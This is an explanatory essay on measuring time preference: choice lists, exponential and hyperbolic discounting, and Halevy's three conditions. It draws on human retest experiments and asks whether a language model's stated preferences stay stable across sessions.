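# Do a Language Model's Stated Preferences Stay the Same Over Time?

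## Choosing between earlier and later rewards

A large language model, such as Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text and writes replies to what a user types. Suppose a user asks one whether it would take $100 now or $105 in a week, and it picks the $100. A month later the user asks again, and it picks the $105. Economists have asked people such questions for decades to measure time preference, the weight someone gives to earlier rewards over later ones. If a person's answer changed, economists would at least consider that the person's preference had changed. A model's preference may have changed too, if it has one. But chance may also have settled both answers, because the software picks its words partly at random. The user may have worded the question a little differently, or the company that runs the model may have altered the model or the instructions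 it receives before the user's message.

Whether these answers stay the same matters because people rely on them. People ask models how much to save for retirement and whether to pay off a loan early, and advice on either depends on how much weight the future gets relative to the present. Models also act for users over long periods, and if the weight they give the future changes partway through a task, they can undo their earlier work. Researchers also give models economists' questionnaires and infer the models' values from the answers, which only makes sense if those values are roughly the same a month later.

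### Choice lists and switching points

Economists learn little from a single question, because someone who turns down $105 in a week for a smaller, earlier reward might accept $106 or might require $500. They therefore ask a series of questions, each offering a smaller reward paid earlier (the sooner option) and a larger reward paid later (the later option). When one of the amounts changes from line to line, the series is called a choice list.

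In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) gave such lists to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. One of them, from the *Supplement to "Time Consistency"* (Halevy, 2015), has twelve lines. Option A is always $100 now. Option B is paid in a week and rises from $99 to $110 in one-dollar steps. Halevy included the $99 line, which offers less money for waiting, so that the list would not suggest that a later payment ought to be larger. A student who prefers more money to less should start with A, switch to B at some line and then stay with B. The switching point is the later amount at which the student first chooses B. For example, a student who circles A through the $104 line and B from the $105 line on has a switching point of $105.

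Some answers don't give a single switching point. If a student circles A on every line, the true switching point lies beyond the end of the list, and Halevy recorded it as one dollar above the top amount. Of the 130 students who finished both parts of the main experiment, ten switched more than once, and Halevy excluded them after checking that including them made no significant difference. Anyone who gives the list to a model also needs a rule for such cases, preferably written down before collecting the answers.

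Halevy's students chose between real sums of money, and a roll of a twelve-sided die determined which of their choices was paid out. A model gets nothing, so its answer is a stated preference, meaning what a person or model says it would choose, as opposed to what it does when the choice has effects. For people, this difference seems to matter less than one might expect. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, cites two meta-analyses in which hypothetical rewards made no difference to the results, though Cheung still advises economists to pay participants where they can. It is hard to say what an equivalent check on a model would be.

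The format of the question matters more. Instead of using a list, a researcher can ask directly for the amount that would make waiting just worthwhile. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people appeared less patient when given lists than when asked directly. Formats also vary in studies of models. One set of trials in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) holds the later amount at about $25, $55 or $85 and varies the sooner amount, which is always available "today". If a researcher used a list in March and a direct question in April, a model's preferences could therefore appear to change even if they had stayed the same.

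### From a switching point to a discount function

If the two options are equally good at the switching point of $105, then $105 next week is worth $100 today, and one dollar next week is worth 100/105, or about 0.952 dollars today. This is the weekly discount factor, the present value of one unit of reward received after a week's delay. The list shows only that $104 was too little and $105 was enough, so the factor lies between 0.952 and 0.962. If the model switches one line earlier or later when asked again, the difference may be due only to rounding.

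A weekly factor does not say what happens over a month or a year. For that one needs a discount function, a rule that gives the discount factor for every delay. Doyle (2013), in *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models*, goes through more than twenty of them. Three do most of the work. Write D for the delay, here in weeks:

- Exponential: δᴰ, with δ between 0 and 1.
- Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kD), with k above 0.
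- Quasi-hyperbolic: 1 if the reward is immediate, and βδᴰ if it is not, with β between 0 and 1.

Under exponential discounting, every extra week of delay removes the same share of the remaining value, like compound interest in reverse. Hyperbolic discounting corresponds to simple interest. Doyle illustrates the difference with a sum that doubles from $200 to $400 in four years, which is growth of 19 per cent a year if the interest compounds and 25 per cent if it does not. For a hyperbolic discounter, the first week of waiting removes a larger share of the value than the tenth. The proportional rate at which value falls at delay D is k/(1 + kD), which shrinks as D grows, while the exponential rate stays constant. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* compares the two. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports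 a k of 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini and 0.013 for a human control group, where a smaller k means more patience.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used the quasi-hyperbolic function to reproduce the hyperbola's steep early drop while keeping most of the exponential's convenient mathematics. The function multiplies the value of every delayed reward by β once and by δ for each period of delay. A β below 1 represents present bias, the extra weight given to an immediate reward. When β equals 1, the function is exponential.

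The table gives the later payment that would match $100 now under each of the three functions. These payments differ greatly, even though all three functions use the same switching point of $105. The quasi-hyperbolic row requires splitting the weekly factor of 0.952 between the two parameters, and the split here, β = 0.953 and δ = 0.999, is only an illustration.

| Function | 1 week | 4 weeks | 52 weeks |
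|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 100/105) | $105 | $122 | $1,264 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.05) | $105 | $120 | $360 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | $105 | $105 | $111 |

So a researcher cannot use a single switching point to distinguish the functions or to separate β from δ. That requires other delays, including a list on which both rewards are in the future. Halevy used one such list, which compared $100 in four weeks with various amounts in five weeks.

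People do not appear to discount later rewards exponentially. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes a 1981 experiment in which Richard Thaler asked people how large a later prize would have to be to match $15 today. The median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent, whereas an exponential discounter would have the same rate at all three delays.

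A falling rate also allows a choice to flip. Suppose someone with a hyperbolic k of 0.06 per week chooses between $100 now and $105 next week. The $105 is worth 105/1.06, or about $99, so this person takes the $100. If both payments are pushed back by four weeks, the $100 is worth 100/1.24, or $80.65, and the $105 is worth 105/1.30, or $80.77, so the same person narrowly prefers to wait. An exponential discounter never flips this way unless, as *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* points out, the smaller reward has a separate rate. A flip between two questions asked on the same day violates stationarity, which is different from giving a new answer a month later.

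Given the evidence on people, I would not rely too heavily on any of the three curves. Cohen and colleagues report that the required return per week falls markedly as the wait gets longer, but only weakly when both payments move into the future together. The hyperbola predicts the first result, and the exponential comes closer to the second. People also discount more in total when an experimenter divides one long interval into shorter ones. In three experiments by Daniel Read, dividing the interval raised the measured return by 40 per cent on average. People are more patient over large sums than small ones, and more patient when the question gives calendar dates instead of delays. Researchers repeating a test should therefore keep the amounts, the delay and the description the same, and compare switching points before fitted curves.

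### What choices about money leave out

The discount factor of 0.952 describes choices between payments, so it doesn't directly measure patience. The list measures what Cohen and colleagues call the required rate of return, which is the extra money, relative to the sooner amount, that makes someone just willing to wait. Here it is about 5 per cent for the week (4.9 per cent by their exact definition, the natural logarithm of 105/100). Economists usually want to know how someone weighs experiences at different times, such as a good meal today against a better one next week. They call the value of such experiences utility. To infer how people weigh utility over time from their choices between payments, economists must assume that people spend the money when it arrives, and that each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the one before.

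Neither assumption is safe. A person who plans ahead spreads a windfall out over time. Cohen and colleagues estimate that $100 received at age 20 should raise her spending by about $5 a year, or roughly a penny a day, so the payment date hardly affects what she consumes or when. She should also ignore her own impatience when she fills in the list. If the $105 she would receive next week is more than she would owe on a $100 loan, she can borrow $100 today, spend it, and repay the loan from the later payment, so her switching point reveals the interest rate she faces.

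Real people do not calculate that carefully, but they do not always spend money as soon as they receive it either. In a study described by Cohen and colleagues, more than half of the participants who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later then waited more than two weeks to cash it. A Danish study offers some evidence that people do spend payments on receipt, since that assumption fitted its data best, but it also relied on the assumption to estimate their attitude to risk. The result that most complicates asking people the same question twice comes from Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens, who looked at answers given by 1,194 people between 1972 and 1974. The return people required for waiting rose by 35 percentage points over the period, but fell for households whose finances improved. Krupka and Stephens attribute this to inflation and tight budgets, and doubt that people's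 patience had changed.

Estimates of impatience also depend on the shape of utility. Somebody who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow may dislike waiting or, as Cheung notes, may not care much about a second apple. If people spend money when they receive it and have no other spending, the estimate should be multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as the amount grows. With γ at 0.5, the estimate of 4.9 per cent for the week falls to about 2.4 per cent. Economists disagree about how large γ is in choices of this kind.

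A model has no living expenses and nothing it looks forward to buying, so it is unclear what its required rate of return represents. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a transcript in which a user asks a chatbot how it chose its switching point on a list with amounts of around 20 cents. The chatbot replied that it had no preferences of its own and no use for money, and that it had estimated where a typical human would switch. A model's account of its own workings can be wrong, but this one may well be right. If so, the answer is a forecast about people, and it could stay the same for years even if the model has no preferences.

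A stable switching point also doesn't guarantee consistent behavior. Cohen and colleagues report that measures of people's time preferences almost always explain less than 5 per cent of the differences in how they save, borrow and make other trade-offs between the present and the future. There is little reason to assume, without testing, that a chatbot's switching point predicts its behavior much better.

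### What can differ between two sessions

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position, it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software then draws one, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one.

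Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.4. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. Someone who asks once in March and once in April will therefore get different answers almost half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the chance of disagreement falls to 0.095. Repeat-run noise is disagreement between answers to an identical prompt sent to the same system at about the same time. It should be greatest near the switching point, where the options are nearly equal and where researchers are looking.

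A session is one conversation with a model, and it starts with no text from earlier sessions unless a memory feature supplies it. Halevy's students could appear consistent by trying to recall what they had circled four weeks before. A model without a memory feature can't match its earlier answers this way in a new session.

A language model's learned content is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and don't change with ordinary use. However, companies do put new models behind old product names. To avoid this, a researcher can request a pinned version, which is a model with an exact version name whose weights should not change. Even then, the answer also depends on the serving system. This includes the system prompt (instructions the operator places before the user's first message), the routing that sends a question to one model or another, the settings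 for how long the model reasons before it replies, and any search or memory.

Unlike a person, a pinned model does not live through the month between two tests. If the weights and the user's message are identical and the session is fresh, a different answer must come from sampling or from the serving system. The passage of time can affect the answer only through text given to the model, such as a date in the system prompt, a news story from a search, or a note saved from an earlier chat.

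## Three conditions for a preference that lasts

Suppose someone says on 1 June that $105 in a week is exactly as good as $100 today. A researcher could test whether that preference lasts in two ways. One is to repeat the question word for word on 29 June, so that "today" now means 29 June. The other is to ask on 1 June about $100 on 29 June against a larger sum on 6 July, then ask about the same two dates again on 29 June. A person or a model can pass one check and fail the other. Halevy defines a condition for each check, adds a third about answers given on a single date, and proves how the three are related.

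### The definitions

Write (p, s) for a payment of p dollars on calendar date s. The sign ∼ₛ means that the agent is indifferent between two payments when someone asks on date s, the elicitation date. All three conditions start from the same statement:

(p, s + m) ∼ₛ (q, s + n)

In words, the agent is indifferent on date s between p dollars after a delay of m and q dollars after a delay of n. Each condition pairs this statement with a second one involving another date, t, and requires that both be true or both be false for all amounts, delays and dates.

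| Condition | Second statement | What moves from s to t |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | (p, t + m) ∼ₛ (q, t + n) | The payments |
| Time invariance | (p, t + m) ∼ₜ (q, t + n) | The payments and the elicitation date |
| Time consistency | (p, s + m) ∼ₜ (q, s + n) | The elicitation date |

Suppose a person on 1 June is indifferent between $100 that day and $105 on 8 June. Under stationarity, the person is also indifferent that day between $100 on 29 June and $105 on 6 July, because only the amounts and the week between them count. Under time invariance, the person is indifferent on 29 June between $100 that day and $105 a week later. Halevy compares this to judging payments by a stopwatch that restarts whenever someone asks. Under time consistency, which concerns payments with fixed dates, the person ranks $100 on 29 June against $105 on 6 July the same way on 29 June as on 1 June. Anyone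 who makes a plan and means to carry it out needs this condition.

### Why any two imply the third

The example gives three statements:

- A: on 1 June, $100 on 1 June is as good as $105 on 8 June.
- B: on 1 June, $100 on 29 June is as good as $105 on 6 July.
- C: on 29 June, $100 on 29 June is as good as $105 on 6 July.

Stationarity requires A to agree with B, time invariance requires A to agree with C, and time consistency requires B to agree with C. If A agrees with both B and C, then B and C must agree. Halevy's general proof works the same way. Each line below starts from (p, s + m) ∼ₛ (q, s + n) and applies two conditions in turn to derive the third.

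1. Time invariance gives (p, t + m) ∼ₜ (q, t + n). Stationarity on date t then moves the payments back, giving (p, s + m) ∼ₜ (q, s + n), which is time consistency.
2. Time consistency gives (p, s + m) ∼ₜ (q, s + n). Stationarity on date t moves the payments forward, giving (p, t + m) ∼ₜ (q, t + n), which is time invariance.
3. Time invariance gives (p, t + m) ∼ₜ (q, t + n). Time consistency moves the elicitation date back, giving (p, t + m) ∼ₛ (q, t + n), which is stationarity.

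Every step also works in reverse, as the definitions require. The first two lines use stationarity on the later date, so stationarity has to hold whenever someone asks.

An agent therefore can't break just one of the conditions. If stationarity fails, for example, time invariance or time consistency must fail too, and a researcher who has asked on only one date can't tell which.

To test the conditions, Halevy uses three choice lists, each with a sooner option of $100 and a later option one week after it. Their switching points have short names:

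- x1 comes from the list that compares now with next week, in week 0.
- x2 comes from the list that compares week 4 with week 5, also in week 0.
- x2.1 comes from the list that compares week 4 with week 5, but in week 4.

Stationarity implies x1 = x2, time invariance implies x1 = x2.1, and time consistency implies x2 = x2.1. Equal switching points don't prove that the conditions hold in general, because they cover only one sum, one delay and two elicitation dates. An agent could still violate a condition over a larger sum or a longer wait.

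### Three invented agents

Agent (a) is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a β of 0.95 and a weekly δ of 0.995. When the $100 is immediate, the agent multiplies next week's payment by βδ, or 0.94525, and so needs $105.79 (100/0.94525) to wait. When both payments lie in the future, β applies to both and cancels, so the agent needs $100.50 (100/0.995). In week 4 the $100 is immediate again, and the agent needs $105.79.

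Agent (b) discounts exponentially, but its rate depends on the date. In week 0 its weekly discount factor is 0.99, so it needs 100/0.99, or $101.01, to delay a $100 payment by a week, whether the payment is due soon or much later. By week 4 the factor has dropped to 0.96, perhaps because the rent is due, and the agent needs $104.17.

Agent (c) isn't impatient, but on the first day it thinks there is only a 95 per cent chance that the researcher will ever come back with money. So it needs a promise of 100/0.95, or $105.26, to give up $100 in hand. Its doubt applies equally to weeks 4 and 5, so $100 in week 5 is enough for it to give up $100 in week 4. When the researcher does come back in week 4, the doubt disappears, and $100 in week 5 is still enough.

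| Agent | x1 | x2 | x2.1 | The only condition it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Present bias | $105.79 | $100.50 | $105.79 | Time invariance |
| (b) Changing discount factor | $101.01 | $101.01 | $104.17 | Stationarity |
| (c) Distrust at the start | $105.26 | $100.00 | $100.00 | Time consistency |

The result for agent (c) depends on its doubt being about the first day only. If the agent became just as suspicious again in week 4 and gave the week-5 payment a 95 per cent chance, its x2.1 would be $105.26, and it would have the same pattern as agent (a).

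The table gives exact points of indifference, which a list in $1 steps does not measure. On such a list, agent (a) switches at $106, $101 and $106, and agent (b) at $102, $102 and $105. Agent (c) switches at $106 on the first list. On the other two it is indifferent on the $100 line and may circle either option, so it could switch at $100 on one and $101 on the other without any change in its preferences. Halevy therefore analyses the data twice, once counting only equal switching points as agreement and once allowing a gap of one dollar.

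Allowing a dollar's gap makes mild present bias hard to detect. If agent (a) had a β of 0.99 instead of 0.95, its first two indifference points would be $101.52 and $100.50. It would switch at $102 and $101, so the analysis that allows this gap would class it as stationary.

### Reversals within a session and across sessions

Suppose each agent can have $100 in week 4 or $103 in week 5. In week 0, all three prefer the $103. In week 4, agents (a) and (b) change their minds and take the $100, while agent (c) still waits. Economists call such a change a dynamic preference reversal.

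Most experiments have only one session, so researchers look instead for a static reversal, which is a change in preference between two questions asked on the same day. With the same $100 and $103, agents (a) and (c) both show a static reversal, because they refuse to wait now but would wait later. Agent (b) waits in both cases and shows none. The one-session test is therefore wrong about two of the three agents, since agent (c) will stick to its plan despite its static reversal and agent (b) will not.

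In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender objects to calling the static pattern a reversal, because the agent holds both preferences at the same time and has not changed its mind. To predict a broken plan from this pattern, a researcher has to assume time invariance, meaning that in week 4 the agent will treat "now against next week" as it does today. Cheung says the usual one-session design relies on the same assumption, and considers asking again later the more direct test.

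A person's answers at a single point in time can also show more impatience about a later week than about the first. Halevy imagines a student who expects to miss more classes as the end of term approaches, and so worries more about collecting a payment in week 5 than in week 1. She therefore demands more for the later week of waiting. If her attendance matches her forecast, she will give the same answer in week 4, so she is consistent although her preferences are not stationary.

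### Which discount functions are consistent

Agent (c) stays consistent because its doubt reduces the value of both future payments by the same proportion. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a general version of this in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Their agent can use a different set of discount weights at each date. It is time consistent exactly when, at each later date, its weights for the remaining dates are the original ones all multiplied by one common number.

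In week 0, agent (c) gives weeks 4 and 5 a weight of 0.95 each. In week 4 it gives them a weight of 1 each, which is the same pair multiplied by 1/0.95. Agent (a)'s weights start in the ratio 1:0.995 and end in the ratio 1:0.94525, so no single multiplier turns the first pair into the second. Agent (b) fails for the same reason, since its ratio changes from 1:0.99 to 1:0.96.

A consistent agent therefore doesn't have to discount exponentially. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that values all rewards equally until a fixed final date and places no value on rewards after it. This agent never revises a plan, even though the weight it gives to rewards drops from one to zero at that date.

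Consistency implies exponential discounting only if the agent is also time invariant, meaning that it uses the same discount function D at every date. Let D(n) be the weight on a delay of n weeks, with D(0) = 1. In week 0, the weight on week 5 relative to week 4 is D(5)/D(4). In week 4, it is D(1)/D(0), which equals D(1). If the agent is consistent, these two ratios are equal, and the same argument for every other pair of neighbouring weeks gives D(n + 1)/D(n) = D(1) for all n. So D(n) = D(1)^n, which is exponential discounting. The economist Robert Strotz published the original version of this result in 1955.

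Governments can break the condition too. Webb (2026) reports in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* that the United States assesses public projects at a constant discount rate of 2 per cent a year. Britain uses 3.5 per cent for delays up to 30 years, 3 per cent from 31 to 75 years, and 2.5 per cent beyond that. British officials might compare a benefit of £100 in 40 years with one of £103.20 in 41 years. At 3 per cent, the later benefit needs to be only £103 to match the earlier one, so they would choose it. Twenty years on, the delays would be 20 and 21 years, so the rate would be 3.5 per cent and the later benefit would need to be £103.50. If their successors apply the same schedule, they will reverse the decision even though neither project has changed.

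### Whether a rational agent must satisfy them

None of the conditions limits how impatient an agent may be. An exponential discounter that halves the value of a payment for every week of delay needs $200 on all three lists and satisfies all three conditions. Some philosophers consider any such discounting a mistake. They think a rational person gives no less weight to a benefit merely because it comes later, a view Greene defends in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. Their view restricts the size of the discount, while the three conditions restrict only its pattern.

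Stationarity is not very plausible as a requirement of rationality. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want one every day. This person had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will certainly have a glass in nine days. They can reasonably want wine today and no wine in ten days, even though these preferences violate stationarity. The preferences are still consistent over time, because on day ten the person will still want to skip the wine. Callender makes a similar point about someone who would rather not eat fish two evenings in a row.

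The wine drinker also violates time invariance, answering yes to "wine today?" now and no on day ten. The post concludes that invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. It also disputes Halevy's remark that the theorem assumes nothing about separability, the idea that the value of an outcome on one day doesn't depend on what happens on other days. The proof is still valid, because it only rearranges statements about dated outcomes, but the objection affects how to interpret a failure of invariance. If someone's answer changes because one questionnaire came just after payday and the other just before, their attitude to waiting may not have changed.

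Calendar dates can also matter in themselves. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* repeats an example from Strotz, who wanted champagne delivered on his birthday and not a day later. One reply is to treat birthday champagne as a different good from ordinary champagne, so the preference is about the good and not the date. This preserves invariance, but the same move could explain away almost any violation. Webb instead lets tastes change and holds only the discount schedule fixed. Under this weaker invariance, an agent choosing when to enjoy a temporary improvement ranks the possible periods the same way at every date, even if its idea of an improvement has changed.

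*A Derivation* still argues for stationarity from the other two conditions. If it shouldn't matter to a rational agent whether a date is present or future, the agent will be time consistent. If a date's place in the calendar shouldn't matter either, the agent will be time invariant. Stationarity then follows from Halevy's theorem. Anyone who finds the wine drinker reasonable has to reject one of the two premises, and the one about the calendar is easier to give up.

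The usual argument for time consistency is that other people can exploit an agent that lacks it. Suppose agent (a) starts with a claim to $100 in week 4. In week 0, a trader offers to swap it for a claim to $103 in week 5, with a $1 fee payable in week 4. The agent accepts because in week 0 it values the $103 at about $102.49 in week-4 money. In week 4, the trader offers $99 in cash for the claim to $103. The agent now values $103 next week at only $97.36, so it accepts again. After paying the fee, it has $98 instead of the $100 it would have had by refusing both trades. Agent (b), whose answers in the first session looked faultless, also accepts both offers. Agent (c) accepts the first and refuses the second.

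Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, likewise treats an exploitable form of discounting as irrational. How much this proves is open to dispute, because the exploitation works only if a trader knows the agent's future preferences and the agent does not foresee them. *A Derivation* asks whether someone who discounts at 4.99 per cent in one period and 5 per cent in all the others is really irrational if nobody is waiting to take advantage. A theorem by Lattimore and Hutter supports this doubt. It shows that an inconsistent agent's loss, as judged by the agent at the outset, is limited by the total amount its discount weights shift over time, so tiny shifts can do only limited harm.

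Large shifts can ruin an agent even when no trader is involved. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward that grows the longer it waits. At the first step, it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it sees a bigger reward one step later and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing.

Even so, changing one's mind is often sensible. A student who planned to wait for the larger payment may get an unexpected bill and need cash when the date arrives. Tastes also change. Someone who used to prefer chocolate ice cream to coffee makes no mistake by choosing coffee now. In both cases x2 and x2.1 could differ, so the agent would fail Halevy's condition without having reasoned badly.

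New information can produce a pattern that looks like weak will. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20 per cent chose one when they got a surprise chance to revise. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that consistent people could produce these figures. In their example, each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling overfull on the day. The healthy snack is better by 5 units of utility for someone who is overfull, and the unhealthy one is better by 1 unit for everyone else. Someone who does not yet know how she will feel expects the unhealthy snack to be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 units relative to the healthy one, so she picks the healthy one. If 38 per cent of people are in this position and the rest already know how they will feel,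 then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about half, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, only the overfull 20 per cent choose it, and everybody who switches moves to the unhealthy snack.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is widespread. Their main result covers any choice between two options, and choices among more options if they become less attractive the further they are from the agent's favourite. In these cases, a change of choice rules out a consistent agent only if the later ranking of some pair is always the reverse of the earlier one. They know of no experiment of this kind with a result that extreme. A researcher can estimate inconsistency from less extreme data if the choices involve something whose value to the agent stays the same between the two dates. Strack and Taubinsky suggest money paid far in the future.

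## Experiments that ask people twice

Much of the evidence that people grow impatient as a reward approaches comes from experiments with only one session. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered 36 people choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delay to both. As the delays shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller. Keren and Roelofsma (1995) gave participants a choice between a smaller payment and a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller payment was immediate, 82 per cent took it, but only 37 per cent did when it was 26 weeks away.

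These are static reversals, which don't necessarily lead people to break their plans. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) give the example of a teenager who prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks because his girlfriend's birthday is in three weeks. He would also rather have $110 in 30 weeks than $100 in 26, and he has no reason to change his mind when week 26 arrives.

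A changed answer isn't clear evidence of inconsistent preferences if people learned something between the two times they were asked. In a 1984 study, many women who had opposed anaesthesia during childbirth changed their minds once labour became painful, and researchers have often cited this as evidence of hyperbolic discounting. Read and colleagues point out that almost all the women who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may have underestimated the pain. Women who had given birth before mostly kept to their decision.

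The first experiments to ask people about money twice had conflicting results. In 1983, Ainslie and Haendel had 23 patients in a substance abuse programme choose between a sum on Friday and 25 per cent more on the following Monday, then let them choose again on the Friday. Some patients took part more than once. In total, the patients changed to the sooner payment 26 times and to the later one four times. Sayman and Öncüler used almost the same design in 2009 with 38 business students, who changed to the sooner payment 29 times and to the later one 66 times. Read and colleagues suspect that the participants influenced each other. The patients may have encouraged one another to take cash for the weekend, while the business students may have pointed out which option paid more. The patients may also have realised that their first answers weren't binding, and given them less thought.

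### Halevy's students

Halevy ran his experiment in weekly economics tutorials that the students had to attend, so they could collect a later payment without making an extra trip. Besides the three $100 lists, each student filled in three matching lists with a sooner payment of $10. The later payment on these lists rose from $9.90 to $11 in ten-cent steps.

Of the 149 students who came to the first session, 130 completed the second. Halevy excluded the ten who had switched more than once and three who always chose the later payment, even when it was smaller, which left 117. In 2013 he ran a follow-up with a different payment rule and a gap of five weeks instead of four. Of the 72 students in the follow-up, 63 completed both sessions and 59 gave usable answers.

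On average, the 117 students switched at $103.68 when choosing between now and next week (x1), and at $104.21 when choosing between week 4 and week 5 (x2). When week 4 came, they switched at $104.92 (x2.1). Of the three differences between these averages, only the rise from x1 to x2.1 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the group as a whole violated time invariance.

Individual changes can cancel out in an average, so Halevy also grouped the students by which of their own switching points matched. The table gives the results for the $100 lists.

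| Conditions satisfied | Main experiment | Follow-up | Main experiment, allowing a $1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) | 56 (48%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) | 11 (9%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) | 24 (21%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) | 14 (12%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) | 12 (10%) |

In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students (48 per cent) were time consistent. Only three had the pattern of a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, with x1 and x2.1 equal and x2 lower. In the follow-up, five of the 59 had that pattern.

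These counts probably understate present bias, because a student had to choose exactly the same line in two sessions four weeks apart to be counted. A present-biased student whose choices differed by one line would meet none of the conditions. But present bias doesn't account for most of the inconsistency. Of the 61 students who changed their answer about weeks 4 and 5, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a split that chance could easily produce.

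A test with a single session would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students, about a third. It would have passed the 66 students whose first two switching points agreed, but 25 of them changed their answer in week 4. It would have failed the other 51, although 15 of them kept their original answer.

In the first two columns of results, a circled answer counts as a strict preference. In the last, it counts as a weak one, so the student may have been indifferent on that line. The weak reading raises the share of time-consistent students to 60 per cent and halves the group that satisfies none of the conditions. But the group that satisfies only stationarity barely shrinks, from 25 to 24, because most of those students' answers moved by more than one line.

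### Paying for two answers to one question

Because the lists used to measure x2 and x2.1 concern the same two dates, it is hard to give students a reason to answer both honestly. Halevy considered three ways to pay them.

He didn't pay for both answers, because a student paid for both might have chosen the later payment on one list and the sooner payment on the other, just to have some money in each week.

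The experimenter could instead have kept the second list secret and paid only for the answers on it. The students would then have taken their first answers seriously, believing them to be final. But this comes close to deceiving them, and economists try to avoid such surprises because they can't tell how people will react. A surprised student may wonder whether they will still be paid, or whether the experimenter disliked their first answers.

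In the main experiment, Halevy chose a third option. He told the students about the second list in advance, and a coin toss decided which of the two answers counted. Some students might have been consistent only to avoid a gamble, since the coin toss made no difference if they answered both lists identically.

To check this, Halevy used the secret second list in the follow-up. He told the students only that there would be a second part and that they had to complete it to be paid. The share of time-consistent students fell from 48 to 42 per cent, and Halevy concludes that the wish to avoid a gamble does not explain the high rate of consistency. The follow-up had only 59 students, so he could have missed a moderate effect.

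Halevy never showed the students their earlier answers, because he wanted to make it harder for them to treat the two lists as one gamble and to remove the temptation to match old answers to look consistent. The instructions for the second session allowed them to choose exactly as before or differently, as the supplement to his paper shows. A student who remembered a switching point could still repeat it.

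### Distrust and the need for cash

The 15 students who satisfied only time consistency may have doubted that Halevy would come back with the money. Eight of them demanded more to give up an immediate payment than a future one, as a distrustful student would. The other seven did the opposite, as a student might if they expected to miss more classes towards the end of term.

A smaller experiment that Halevy ran in 2009, before he began giving students the consent form 48 hours in advance, provides slightly better evidence for distrust. Half the students began a week after the others. Four of the 28 students in the first group were time consistent but not stationary, compared with none of the 30 in the later group. Halevy suspects that trust grew as the experiment went on, which is reasonable but rests on four students. The difference between the groups largely disappeared after he started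 posting the form early.

A need for cash may explain more of the changes. In the main experiment, 25 students took an immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, turning down even $110 a week later. Only four of them gave the same answer to "now or next week?" in both sessions. The 25 also include 18 of the 37 students who became less patient about weeks 4 and 5. Halevy thinks the 25 were short of money, although he infers this from their answers and not from their bank balances. Leaving them out raises the share of time-consistent students to 55 per cent. Among the students who remain, 15 of the 53 with stationary answers also changed their minds, so some changes are still unexplained.

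Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, did have financial records for their participants, 240 people from farming households in Nigeria whom interviewers were already visiting every week to ask about money and health. Each participant divided ten vouchers between two dates a month apart. A voucher for the later date was worth 200 naira, and one for the sooner date was worth between 100 and 200. The most anyone could earn was about three days' wages. Participants first divided vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and separately between two and three months from now. Two months later, the interviewers came back unannounced, showed participants how they had divided the vouchers for the second pair of dates, and let them divide those vouchers again.

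The results resemble Halevy's, despite the different method and population. In Nigeria, 37 per cent of participants satisfied all three conditions and 20 per cent satisfied only stationarity. About 44 per cent changed their division at the second visit. Only 10 per cent showed present bias both within the first visit and between the two visits, the pattern expected of a hyperbolic discounter.

The financial records help explain the rest. Janssens and colleagues looked at people who had little access to credit and whose households had lost more than 80 per cent of their wealth between the visits. Of these people, 47 per cent had shown no present bias at the first visit but moved vouchers to the sooner date at the second, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. A researcher who saw only the voucher choices might have attributed this change to weak will rather than a shortage of money.

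### Which way people change their minds

If present bias is common, people who change their minds should mostly switch to the sooner payment. Read and colleagues tested this by email, so that participants would answer alone. On the first of four Tuesdays, people chose one payment from each of a series of pairs. The payments in each pair differed by £1 and one week, starting with £20 within a day or £21 a week later. On the following Tuesdays, they chose again from the pairs whose payments were still to come. Of 187 people, 128 answered every week.

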